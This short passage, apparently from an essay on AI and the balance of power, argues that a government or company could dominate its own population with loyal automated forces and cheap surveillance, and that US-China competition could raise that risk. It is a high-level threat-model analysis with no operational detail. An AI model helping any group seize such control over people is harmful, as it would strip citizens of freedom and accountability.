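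A decisive lead over every nuclear power looks unlikely in the next few years, though a sudden acceleration in AI progress could change that. A decisive lead over the people of one country would require much less. A government or company would need loyal automated forces and cheap surveillance, but no defence against nuclear missiles. Close competition between the United States and China does little to protect their own citizens from this, and could increase the danger if each government automates its army to keep up with the other.
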